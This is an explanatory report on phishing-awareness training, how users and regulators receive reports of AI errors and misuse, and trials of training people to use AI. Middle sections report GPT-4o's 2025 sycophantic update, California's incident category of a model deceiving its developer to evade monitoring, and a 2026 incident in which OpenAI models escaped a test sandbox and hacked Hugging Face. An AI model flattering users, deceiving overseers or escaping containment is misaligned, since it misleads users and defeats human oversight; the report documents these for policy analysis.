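Interviews with 25 employees support the idea that the training's content matters little. Most of those who had failed a test remembered the training page, but almost none had read it. Some had no time, and others closed it once they realized they had failed. The few who read it felt they already knew the rules. One employee had been "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway. Another mistook the page for a feature that the IT department had built to protect staff, which fits the explanation for the 2022 result.

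If the benefit comes from being reminded, it should fade with time after each reminder. Lain and colleagues suggest that this is why some experiments with longer gaps between emails found no improvement.

*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat clicking using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of that gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people, such as their technical skill or the pressures of their job. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

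Even the low estimate is slightly in the wrong direction. But it relies on statistical adjustments rather than random assignment, and everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the effect of the lesson can't be separated from the effect of clicking.

The design of the page may matter. With a plain page, a click raised the chance of another by about 6.2 points. When the page both urged people to report suspicious emails and discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that scammers exploit, the increase was close to zero. Each campaign had its own email and page, so differences between the emails could explain some of this. Hydari and colleagues tested only how these pages affected repeat clicking, not whether urging people to report led to more reports.

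### How a few alert people can protect many

An attacker who emails a whole company may need only one employee to give up a password. At the 12% click rate of the hospital's training groups, the chance that nobody in a group of 100 clicks is less than one in 300,000. If individuals get better at resisting these emails, there will be fewer victims, but the number can't realistically fall to zero. Having many employees helps the defender with collective detection, in which employees alert the company to an attack, because only one of them needs to report it.

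The 2022 experiment tested this with a button for reporting suspicious emails, which the company gave to about 21,000 employees. Employees used it at a steady rate for all 15 months. Participants reported about 9% of the simulated emails they received. Around a tenth of those reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

If each person has a probability r of reporting an email, the chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With the rates from the experiment, taking 35% as the share of reports within half an hour, this gives:

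| People who receive the email | At least one report within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 100 | 61% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that the email is average in difficulty. Employees reported the most obvious of the eight emails about three times as often as the least obvious, so a clever scam would take longer to be reported. But reporting can be more common. In a 2026 test with more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 16.8% reported the simulated email and 7.2% clicked (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, *Phish Out of Water*, 2026).

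Employees also used the button to report real attacks, making 918 reports of phishing emails in the last five months. By searching for similar messages, the company linked these reports to 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, or about 31 emails per report. Lain and colleagues conclude that reporting would have revealed these campaigns soon after they began, though they did not measure how many people it protected.

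Reports were correct 68% of the time, but that figure overstates how accurate staff were with real emails, because most of the reported emails were the company's own simulations. Only 18% of the 7,191 other emails that staff reported were malicious, while 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The company handled the reports easily because an automatic filter sorted them, leaving its IT staff to decide only about 1.5 cases a day. Excess suspicion does much less harm here than when a chatbot user rejects a right answer, since a false alarm mostly uses a little processing time.

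An employee's report of a phishing email has to arrive early to do much good. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), the first report of a simulated phishing email came before the first click for 9 of the 17 emails that received both. In those cases the report typically came about half an hour before the click, so a company would need to react quickly, probably with software that removes the email from other inboxes.

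Collective detection also depends on many people receiving the same message, so it offers little protection against a scam written for one person. It needs someone who receives the reports and can act on them for everyone, and users who report a chatbot's mistakes may not have such a person.

### Does training produce more reports?

An early analysis suggested that it does. In a poster on about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, found that people who had done interactive exercises reported simulated phishing 37% more often than untrained people, and 25% more often than people who had only had lectures. Their full study of 12,511 employees did not bear this out:

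| Training before the test | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Video lectures and a quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| The same plus interactive exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The untrained group was so small that the exercises could still have raised reporting by a third. But the two trained groups were large, and the gap between them was 0.4 points (95% confidence interval about −0.7 to 1.5). A 25% advantage over lectures would be 2.4 points, so the full data rule it out.

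This is a tougher test of training than the hospital's. The company required the training, and everyone in the analysis had completed it, so the result can't be due to people closing the training page. The exercises also covered how to use the report button. Staff may still have clicked through without paying much attention, as people often do with compulsory courses.

Rewards did no better. In the 2024 experiment, the Swiss company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, and they reported no more than the others. Most of those interviewed said a prize would not influence them, and one said, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing."

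Reporting seems to be largely a habit of certain people. In the university records, employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Since a large company needs only a few quick reports, keeping these people active may matter more than persuading everyone else to report.

Telling employees that their reports were useful might lead them to report more. In the 2022 experiment, employees who received confirmation that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who received none. But the group without confirmation included people who had been assigned to receive it but had only ever reported harmless emails. These people may report less anyway, which would make the confirmation look more effective than it was.

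## Do AI users report errors and misuse, and does anyone act on the reports?

AI users do report errors and misuse, but few of the organizations that receive these reports publish how many arrive or what happens to them. The published counts are tiny compared with the number of users. Companies have sometimes acted within days when many people complained publicly about the same fault. Someone who reports a problem that only they have seen has much less reason to expect a response, even if they have had good AI literacy training.

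### Buttons and company forms

The easiest way to report a bad answer is to press the thumbs-down button under it. This typically sends the company the conversation as well as the rating, so staff could see what went wrong. But companies mostly use ratings in bulk, to train and evaluate models, and nobody writes back to the user. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to publish how many ratings they receive, how many are about errors, or how many lead to a correction.

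User ratings can change a model, though not always for the better. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company traced this partly to new training that rewarded the kind of answer that got a thumbs-up. People tend to like being agreed with, so the training taught the model to please them. Users soon posted examples of the flattery online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

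In this case public complaints worked much better than the buttons. Millions of people were using the same model, so examples accumulated quickly, and anyone could recognize the flattery from a screenshot.

Companies also have forms or email addresses for reporting misuse and flaws, and some pay outside researchers who find serious ones. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, explain why this reporting often fails. There is no standard form for describing an AI flaw, so the company may not be able to reproduce it. Researchers may keep quiet because testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of use, and they could lose their accounts or be sued. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, but a report to the first company doesn't reach the rest. The paper proposes standard reports, legal protection for good-faith research, and a shared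 system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects.

These obstacles are probably worse for ordinary users, who may not know whose model they are using. A student who gets a wrong answer from a homework app can complain to the app's maker, but a different company may have built the model and be the only one able to fix it.

### Complaints to regulators

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. In 2025, Gizmodo asked the agency for a year's complaints about ChatGPT. The agency had received 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Even if only a tenth were American, that would be roughly one complaint a year for every 750,000 American users.

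That rate is a poor measure of how often people notice errors, because most errors are not a matter for a consumer regulator. Some of the 93 complaints were about canceling a subscription. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a separate records request that turned up about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, over deceptive practices, poor service, sexual content and other issues.

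Some of these users knew a lot about the products. In one complaint that FedScoop (2025) released, the writer objected that ChatGPT users could not revoke all their shared-conversation links at once, and that OpenAI hadn't properly warned them that search engines might index those conversations. The writer named the section of the FTC Act that this might violate, and pointed out that defense analysts use ChatGPT too. In the summer of 2025, after press coverage, OpenAI had removed the option that made shared chats searchable.

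The FTC looks for patterns in complaints and makes the complaints available to other law enforcement agencies, but it does not resolve individual cases. A response may therefore take months or years, and it is usually directed at the company, not the person who complained. In October 2026 the agency issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. State attorneys general also take complaints, and Florida's sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, 2026). User complaints may have contributed to both actions, but no published figures show how many did, or how much they mattered compared with news reports and the companies' own disclosures.

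### California's public reporting route

California is unusual in giving the public a legal route to report dangerous AI incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a portal where anyone can file a confidential report.

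Few of the problems that ordinary users run into would qualify. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
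- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a drug and he dies, his family probably has nothing to report under this law. Nobody stole the model, far fewer than 50 people died, a wrong answer isn't obviously a loss of control, and the model didn't deceive its developer.

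Even a report that qualifies may go unread. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. Starting on 1 January 2027, it must publish an annual summary, but only of incidents it has reviewed, so a public report that nobody opened would not be counted. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the California Agency Reports page for this summary, lists no summaries filed so far.

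The state has published no figures on what the portal has received. Both sets of FTC figures came from records requests, but journalists can't easily get California's figures that way because the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act. The law does more for employees who work on safety risks. Large developers must let them raise serious concerns anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them, but the law doesn't require them to answer.

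A major incident in the summer of 2026 also fell outside the law's reporting requirement. OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

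The high threshold has a reasonable purpose, because an emergency office that received every chatbot complaint could miss the urgent ones. But it also excludes most near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, whereas three of California's four categories require actual harm.

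California may widen its AI safety law. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include more reporting of safety incidents and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat sorting the incoming reports as a separate design problem. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

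### What ordinary users find

Better channels are worth building only if users have something useful to report. Shen and colleagues argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) that they do, because users can find problems that organized audits miss, even if they don't know how the algorithm works. The researchers analyzed real cases in which people discovered harmful behavior in a system through everyday use, investigated it and alerted others.

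In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favor white faces. They ran a test that anyone could repeat, posting tall images with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other to see which face appeared in the preview. Twitter later ran its own analysis, found a small bias toward white people, and stopped cropping photos automatically in its mobile app.

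Experts often miss such problems because they don't foresee every setting where people will use a system, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Some behavior is harmful only in a particular context, or in ways that only people who know the context recognize. Their knowledge is of the subject rather than of AI, like the experience in reading mammograms that helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions.

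Successful cases like these show what users can do but not how often they do it. A fault that nobody noticed, or that one person reported to no effect, would not have become a case to study. The Twitter test was also unusually easy, because users needed no expert knowledge to see which face was in the preview. A user who suspects that a chatbot gives some people worse legal advice than others would have to compare many conversations, most of them private.

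Tools can make that sort of comparison easier. Lam and colleagues built one for checking software that rates how toxic online comments are (*End-User Audits*, 2022). Each user labels a few comments, and the tool predicts how that person would label many more and shows where the software disagrees. Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used it to find problems that experts had already documented, as well as some that had received little attention, such as the software's tendency to flag slurs that minority groups have reclaimed. This small study shows that the tool can work, but not how well it would work for the general public.

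Public red-teaming exercises, in which volunteers try to make a model misbehave, also give people a task and someone to report to. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested language models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. They produced over 17,000 conversations, and judges decided whether each claimed success counted. Visitors to a hacker convention are not typical users, and a volunteer trying to break a model is far more alert to faults than someone trying to finish an essay. The exercise shows that many people can find faults when asked to look for them, but not whether they would report faults they came across at home.

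Some companies ask users to help with audits. In interviews for the 2022 study of industry practice, people who run these audits said they had trouble recruiting suitable users and turning users' reports into something engineers could act on.

### Why more AI talent goes with more recorded incidents

*AI literacy for safe deployment* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) compared 62 countries between 2014 and 2024 and found more recorded AI incidents in those that scored higher on an index of AI talent, its measure of AI literacy. The index reflects the supply of people able to develop and deploy AI systems. A country could score highly on it without teaching the public anything about AI, so the study doesn't test the effects of AI courses.

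The incident counts come from an OECD monitor based on news stories, the same kind of data as in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. An incident enters the count only if it happens and a journalist then writes about it. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on how much people use AI, how often that use goes wrong, and what share of the failures reach the press. In this invented example, three countries each record twice as many incidents as a fourth, for three different reasons:

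| | Uses of AI (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Share in the news | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| More use | 200 | 2 | 10% | 40 |
| More dangerous use | 100 | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| Better reporting | 100 | 2 | 20% | 40 |

Harm per use has risen only in the third country. The second has more total harm but may also get twice the benefit, and the fourth has no more harm than before. Park and colleagues recognize part of this problem and describe the higher counts as consistent with greater exposure and capture.

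They also found that the link between talent and incidents is weaker where a country has a more mature "operating environment", an index of the institutions and rules around AI. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b₁T + b₂E + b₃TE

T is the talent score and E is the environment score. One more point of talent changes the logarithm by b₁ + b₃E. Since b₁ is positive and b₃ is negative, the increase gets smaller as E rises. Park and colleagues add that among countries with high talent, those with strong safeguards have fewer expected incidents than those with weak safeguards. That comparison holds talent fixed, so it doesn't show that raising talent reduces incidents in any country.

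They conclude that building up talent without adequate governance may increase the risk to society. This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Good rules may prevent incidents, but the environment index also includes public opinion about AI, and journalists may write fewer critical stories in countries where people feel positive about it. If so, some of the apparent safety would reflect less coverage. Separating these explanations would require a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or audits of a random sample of AI decisions.

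### Why phishing reports are easier to use

Several conditions make reports of scam emails useful to a whole company, and AI users have only some of them:

| | Scam email to a whole company | Wrong answer from a chatbot | Deliberate misuse of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an easy way to report it? | Yes, one button | Usually | Not for a victim who doesn't know which product was used |
| Can the recipient act for everyone? | Yes | Yes, if it is the model's developer | Yes for an online service, no for a downloaded model |
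| Do many people see the same thing? | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Can the recipient check the report? | Usually, and quickly | Depends on the subject | Usually, with access to the conversation |

The third condition matters most when few people report. If each person who meets a fault has a probability r of reporting it, the number who must meet it for an even chance of at least one report is:

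n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

At the 9% reporting rate from the phishing experiment, eight people need to see an error for about an even chance that at least one reports it. If one person in a thousand reports, it takes about 700 people, and if one in 100,000 does, about 69,000. Far more people than that used the flattering version of ChatGPT, but a mistake about one village clinic's opening hours will never reach that many.

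Chatbots generate a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question may not get the same error. But the model they share tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes in different words. A company could detect these patterns by grouping similar complaints, much as employers trace reported emails to larger phishing campaigns.

Checking the reports is harder. An automatic filter could sort most of the phishing reports, but no such filter can exist for long for a chatbot's factual errors, because a developer with software that reliably distinguished wrong answers from right ones could use it to correct the answers before users saw them. The developer therefore needs people, or a stronger model, to judge the difficult reports, and many users will have rejected answers that were right. The extra suspicion that short AI lessons seem to create could make this worse by adding many more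 false alarms.

Misuse is harder than error to catch through user reports, because the only user in the conversation is the one doing wrong. A swindler won't report the chatbot that helps him write his letters, and his victims, who see only the letters, may not know that AI was involved. The company that runs the chatbot can scan its conversations for signs of fraud, and this automatic monitoring is likely to catch far more of this kind of harm than reports from the public.

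Neither method works well when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The developer can't see the conversation and can't withdraw the copy, even if a victim traces the harm to the model.

Reports from bystanders are still useful in some cases. A student who learns that a classmate is making humiliating images of someone can tell a teacher. The teacher can deal with the classmate without knowing which image generator the classmate used, even if the teacher can't do anything about the product. An AI course could reasonably teach students to report this kind of misuse, because they already have a teacher they can tell.

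For most other reports, the main constraint is probably the recipient's capacity to act. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main findings that incidents are detected too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper. A course that doubled the number of reports would do little good if nobody had the time or authority to act on them. Companies could also tell users what happened to their reports, which takes fairly few resources and may have encouraged reporting in the phishing experiment.

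### Does learning about AI change support for regulation?

Legislators can require that someone be responsible for handling reports of AI errors and misuse, which users can't do by themselves. AI literacy might therefore strengthen oversight indirectly, if learning how AI fails makes people more willing to support rules for it. It could also make them less willing, by making AI seem familiar and manageable.

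The closest large experiments tested news headlines rather than lessons. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People in all the groups were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

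Even a few headlines can change what people fear from AI, at least briefly. But people who fear AI don't necessarily support a particular law. They might want strict rules or might avoid using AI, and those who trust neither the companies nor the government may see no point in a reporting office.

None of the trials of AI teaching described so far measured support for regulation, but a question about it would be easy to add. Researchers who already randomly assign people to an AI course or another class could ask both groups, some months later, whether companies should have to answer reports of serious errors. They could also test whether people act by giving everyone a chance to sign a petition or write to a representative, because the media-literacy course in Bihar improved students' judgment without making most of them more willing to act on it in public.

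## How much does AI training raise what people can do?

Training people to use AI can help them accomplish more with it, but the gains in randomized trials are modest and uneven. In one of the better results, ten minutes of training raised law students' exam scores by about a third of a letter grade. Other trials found no clear gain, and one set of instructions made people's work worse. Most research on AI and productivity doesn't measure the effect of training, because it compares people who have AI with people who don't. Measuring that effect requires comparing trained and untrained people who all have AI.

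### Ten minutes of training

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, made that comparison with 164 law students. The students took an issue-spotting exam, which involved identifying the legal problems in a set of facts. Chen and Bao randomly assigned them to work without AI, with an optional chatbot, or with the same optional chatbot and about ten minutes of training.

Among the trained students, 41% used the chatbot, compared with 26% of the untrained students. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained students who had access (p = .027). Access without training did not improve scores over having no AI, and it was associated with shorter answers.

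The training could have raised grades by getting more students to use the chatbot or by helping those who would have used it anyway. Chen and Bao's estimates favor the first explanation, though with wide uncertainty. But the extra users can't easily account for the whole gain of 0.27 grade points. Training added 15 users per 100 students, so if only they benefited, they must have gained an average of 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, almost the difference between a C and an A. More likely, the training also helped other students, or the true gain is smaller than 0.27. It could be much smaller, since the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.51.

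### Guidance for students who are learning

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested encouragement and guidance separately. About 300 econometrics students at a Chilean university had access to a chatbot built from their course materials. Before the midterm, a random third of the class received three emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final, a new random half received three emails on how to use it. These advised students to ask for step-by-step reasoning and verify the answers, and included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback.

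Encouragement raised the share of students who used the chatbot by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but midterm grades rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Guidance raised final-exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations and the pass rate by 13 points, from 65%. The exam gain was in questions that required a written answer, while multiple-choice scores barely changed.

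Gallegos concludes that learning gains come less from adoption than from guidance. The trials give good evidence that guidance helped, but weaker evidence that it helped more than encouragement. The 95% interval for encouragement runs from about −0.17 to 0.28, so encouragement might have worked just as well. The final also carried higher stakes, and the guidance emails raised chatbot use by 11 points too. On the other hand, 35% of the control group also saw the guidance, through friends or by receiving the emails. Gallegos estimates a gain of about 0.39 standard deviations for students who saw the guidance because of the experiment.

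A trial at the University of Nottingham found no such benefit. Franco and colleagues randomly assigned 572 students to study Esperanto with ordinary web browsing, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). The students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 standard deviations above the browsing group, and those with guidance scored 0.12 below it, but neither difference was significant. If the groups were about the same size, the results rule out guidance raising scores by more than about 0.04 standard deviations over ChatGPT alone. However, the students had a 15-minute lesson and about 20 minutes of practice, which left little time to change how they studied.

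The Nottingham exam was unassisted, and the Chilean study also measured what students learned from the chatbot, which can be very different from what they can do while using it. The same review describes a 2023 trial in which 69 young novices learned to program, some with an AI coding tool. The tool raised its users' performance during the lessons by 1.67 standard deviations, but they did no better than the others on a test without it immediately afterward.

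Instruction can also improve one aspect of AI-assisted work without raising the overall score. OpenAI describes an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan in which some students got ChatGPT, some got a critical-thinking exercise, and some got both. Those with both scored about the same as those with ChatGPT alone, but their ideas were more varied. The exercise taught critical thinking rather than how to use AI, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. Still, teaching people to question their assumptions could plausibly have this effect.

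### A training day at Gap

Companies mostly care about the work people produce with AI. Microsoft researchers Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. For the main individual task, the experiment compared standard training on Copilot's features with training in treating it as a "thought partner" and refining its answers through conversation. There was no untrained group for that task.

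Each employee then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at Gap. An AI grader gave the partnership group an average of 18.1 points out of 20 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that was not significant. It gave full marks to 68% of the documents, which left little room for either course to show an advantage. Human graders gave much lower scores, averaging 11.8.

Farach and colleagues then compared how many people got full marks, which seemed to favor partnership training. But many employees never submitted anything, and counting them changes the result:

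| | Standard training | Partnership training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Submitted a document | 123 | 87 |
| Got full marks | 76 | 67 |
| Full marks, as a share of documents | 61.8% | 77.0% |
| Full marks, as a share of everyone assigned | 39.2% | 34.5% |

Partnership training may have helped those who finished, or the weaker writers in that group may have been more likely to give up. The last row isn't good evidence that the training did harm, either, because the partnership group worked in the afternoon and had just done a more frustrating exercise than the standard group, which worked in the morning.

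In that exercise, pairs of employees wrote a plan for adopting AI. The morning pairs worked however they liked. The afternoon pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The afternoon pairs averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning pairs, and 26 of the 97 afternoon pairs produced no document, compared with 4 of the 97 morning pairs. Some afternoon pairs could not connect to the meeting. The AI grader tended to give longer documents higher scores, and adjusting for length cuts the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Time of day may explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it. Telling people exactly how to use AI can evidently do more harm than good, at least when the procedure is awkward.

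### Two trials with doctors

Two medical trials seem to show a much larger benefit from training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reports no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning among American doctors given GPT-4 with no special training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a gain of 27.5 points among trained doctors in Pakistan given GPT-4o. In both trials, all the doctors worked through up to six written cases with conventional resources, and a random half also had the model.

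| | Goh and colleagues | Qazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 50, United States | 58, Pakistan |
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Training in using the model | None | 20 hours, both groups |
| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted gain (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
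| Score of the model alone | 92% | About 83% |

(The American scores are medians and the Pakistani ones are averages.) The model did not clearly save time in either trial.

The difference between the gains is much too large to be chance, but training may not be the cause. Doctors with a model scored about the same in both trials, 76% in the United States and 71% in Pakistan, while doctors without one scored 74% and 43%. The Pakistani doctors had more room to improve, which largely explains their larger gain. The cases and grading may also have differed, so this comparison is rough.

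A fairer measure may be how far the model moved doctors toward the score it achieved by itself. The American doctors covered 2 of the 18 points between their colleagues' score and the model's, or about 11%. The Pakistani doctors covered about 29 of 40 points, or 71%. This suggests that training helped them use the model's abilities. But a doctor who is stuck on a case has less reason to reject a good suggestion than one who already has a diagnosis in mind, so the Pakistani doctors might have covered most of that distance without training.

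All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4, so lack of use doesn't explain the American result, though it might explain the law students' result. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or disregarded good answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help, and note that the model scored 92% on its own with a prompt they had carefully refined. Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points, while the others lost half a point, but there were too few doctors for this difference to mean much.

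A trial that could settle the matter would train half the doctors, then give the model to half of the trained doctors and half of the untrained ones. The effect of training on the benefit from AI would be:

(trained with AI − trained without AI) − (untrained with AI − untrained without AI)

Qazi and colleagues measured the first difference and Goh and colleagues measured the second, but with different doctors and models, a year apart. Subtracting one from the other gives 25.5 points, but we can't know how much of that came from the training. The Pakistani trial was designed without an untrained group. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), planned at least ten hours of training for every doctor, covering how to use the model, write prompts and evaluate the output.

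Even the trained doctors scored 11.5 points lower than the model working alone. They did better than it in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. These cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seems to have missed. Better training might therefore help doctors accept more of the model's good advice while still overriding the bad. Overriding bad advice is hard, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that similarly trained doctors did much worse when researchers planted errors in the advice.

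### When training makes a bad tool more tempting

An early experiment at the Boston Consulting Group raised the possibility that a little training could make people perform worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave some consultants GPT-4, gave others GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it, and had a third group work without AI. On a business problem chosen because the model handled it badly, about 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview.

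The consultants with the overview did about 10 points worse than the untrained users and about 24 points worse than people without AI. With a little over a hundred people in each group, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. If it was real, the overview may have made people more confident in the model, or quicker to hand it the whole problem. Farach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that workers struggle to tell which tasks AI can handle. Models have improved a lot since 2023 and may no longer find this problem hard, but people still have to decide which tasks to give them.

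### Do people who know more about AI use it more?

Training can't raise what people do with AI if it puts them off using it. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. These people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. Their receptivity was not explained by a belief that AI was more capable or more ethical. Learning how a chatbot works might therefore make it less appealing.

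Workplace surveys, by contrast, suggest that AI training increases how much people use AI and how much time they save with it. In research by the consulting firm Protiviti and the London School of Economics, reported by HR Dive, 93% of employees with AI training used AI at work, compared with 57% of those without it. The report also says that training can double the hours people save. But employers may well train the staff whose jobs suit AI best, and keen users probably sign up for more courses, so the survey can't show how much of either difference comes from training.

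The law-school trial is better evidence because Chen and Bao assigned the training at random, and the training raised use. This doesn't contradict Tully and colleagues, who compared people with different levels of knowledge, because a course also gives people a reason to try the tool and perhaps a sense that they have permission. The effect probably also depends on what people think of AI beforehand. Law students who worry about false citations may use a chatbot more once they know how to handle it, while a teenager who finds it magical may use it less after learning how it works.

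### Is skill with AI becoming less valuable?

When GPT-4 was new, users who knew how to prompt it got much better results. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* found that the model performed like a mediocre law student on exams when given basic prompts, but outperformed the average student when given the best ones.

Products can remove that advantage by doing automatically what users were taught to do. For example, prompting courses used to teach people to tell a model to think step by step, but a model that already reasons before it answers doesn't need the instruction. The value of prompting skill is the difference between what an expert and a novice get from the same model, so it shrinks if improvements help the novice more, even if both get better results than before.

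There is some evidence that prompting techniques become less useful as models improve. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave 218 programming tasks to older and newer models from three families, using plain requests and four more elaborate kinds of prompt. The elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's code worse. But they substantially helped the newer of two small Qwen models, especially when they included worked examples. Results for the Mistral models were mixed. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) similarly argues that detailed instructions can interfere with the reasoning of more capable models, and that a good prompt for GPT-4o isn't necessarily good for GPT-5.

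All of these models are now old. If the trend in the GPT models has continued, users of the leading products should gain even less from such techniques today. The Qwen result suggests that people who run small models on their own computers may still benefit from learning these techniques.

The studies above tested prompts without users. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested 1,174 adults on a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. People who used the assistant heavily did well however much time and effort they put in, which suggests that their performance came mostly from the assistant. Everyone then did a follow-up without AI, and heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the first task. People chose how heavily to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

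Training can also help less because people teach themselves. In VU Amsterdam's *Students need to know how to work with AI*, Thibault Schrepel, a law professor there, described having three groups of students improve part of the EU's AI Act. The group given prompts to use with ChatGPT did best. The group whose text already included ChatGPT's suggestions spent much of its class time debating whether to keep them, and did worse on the exam than the group without AI. *Generative AI in Legal Education*, his report on two years of such teaching, says that structured training gave a clear advantage in the first year and a smaller one in the second, as students became more familiar with AI.

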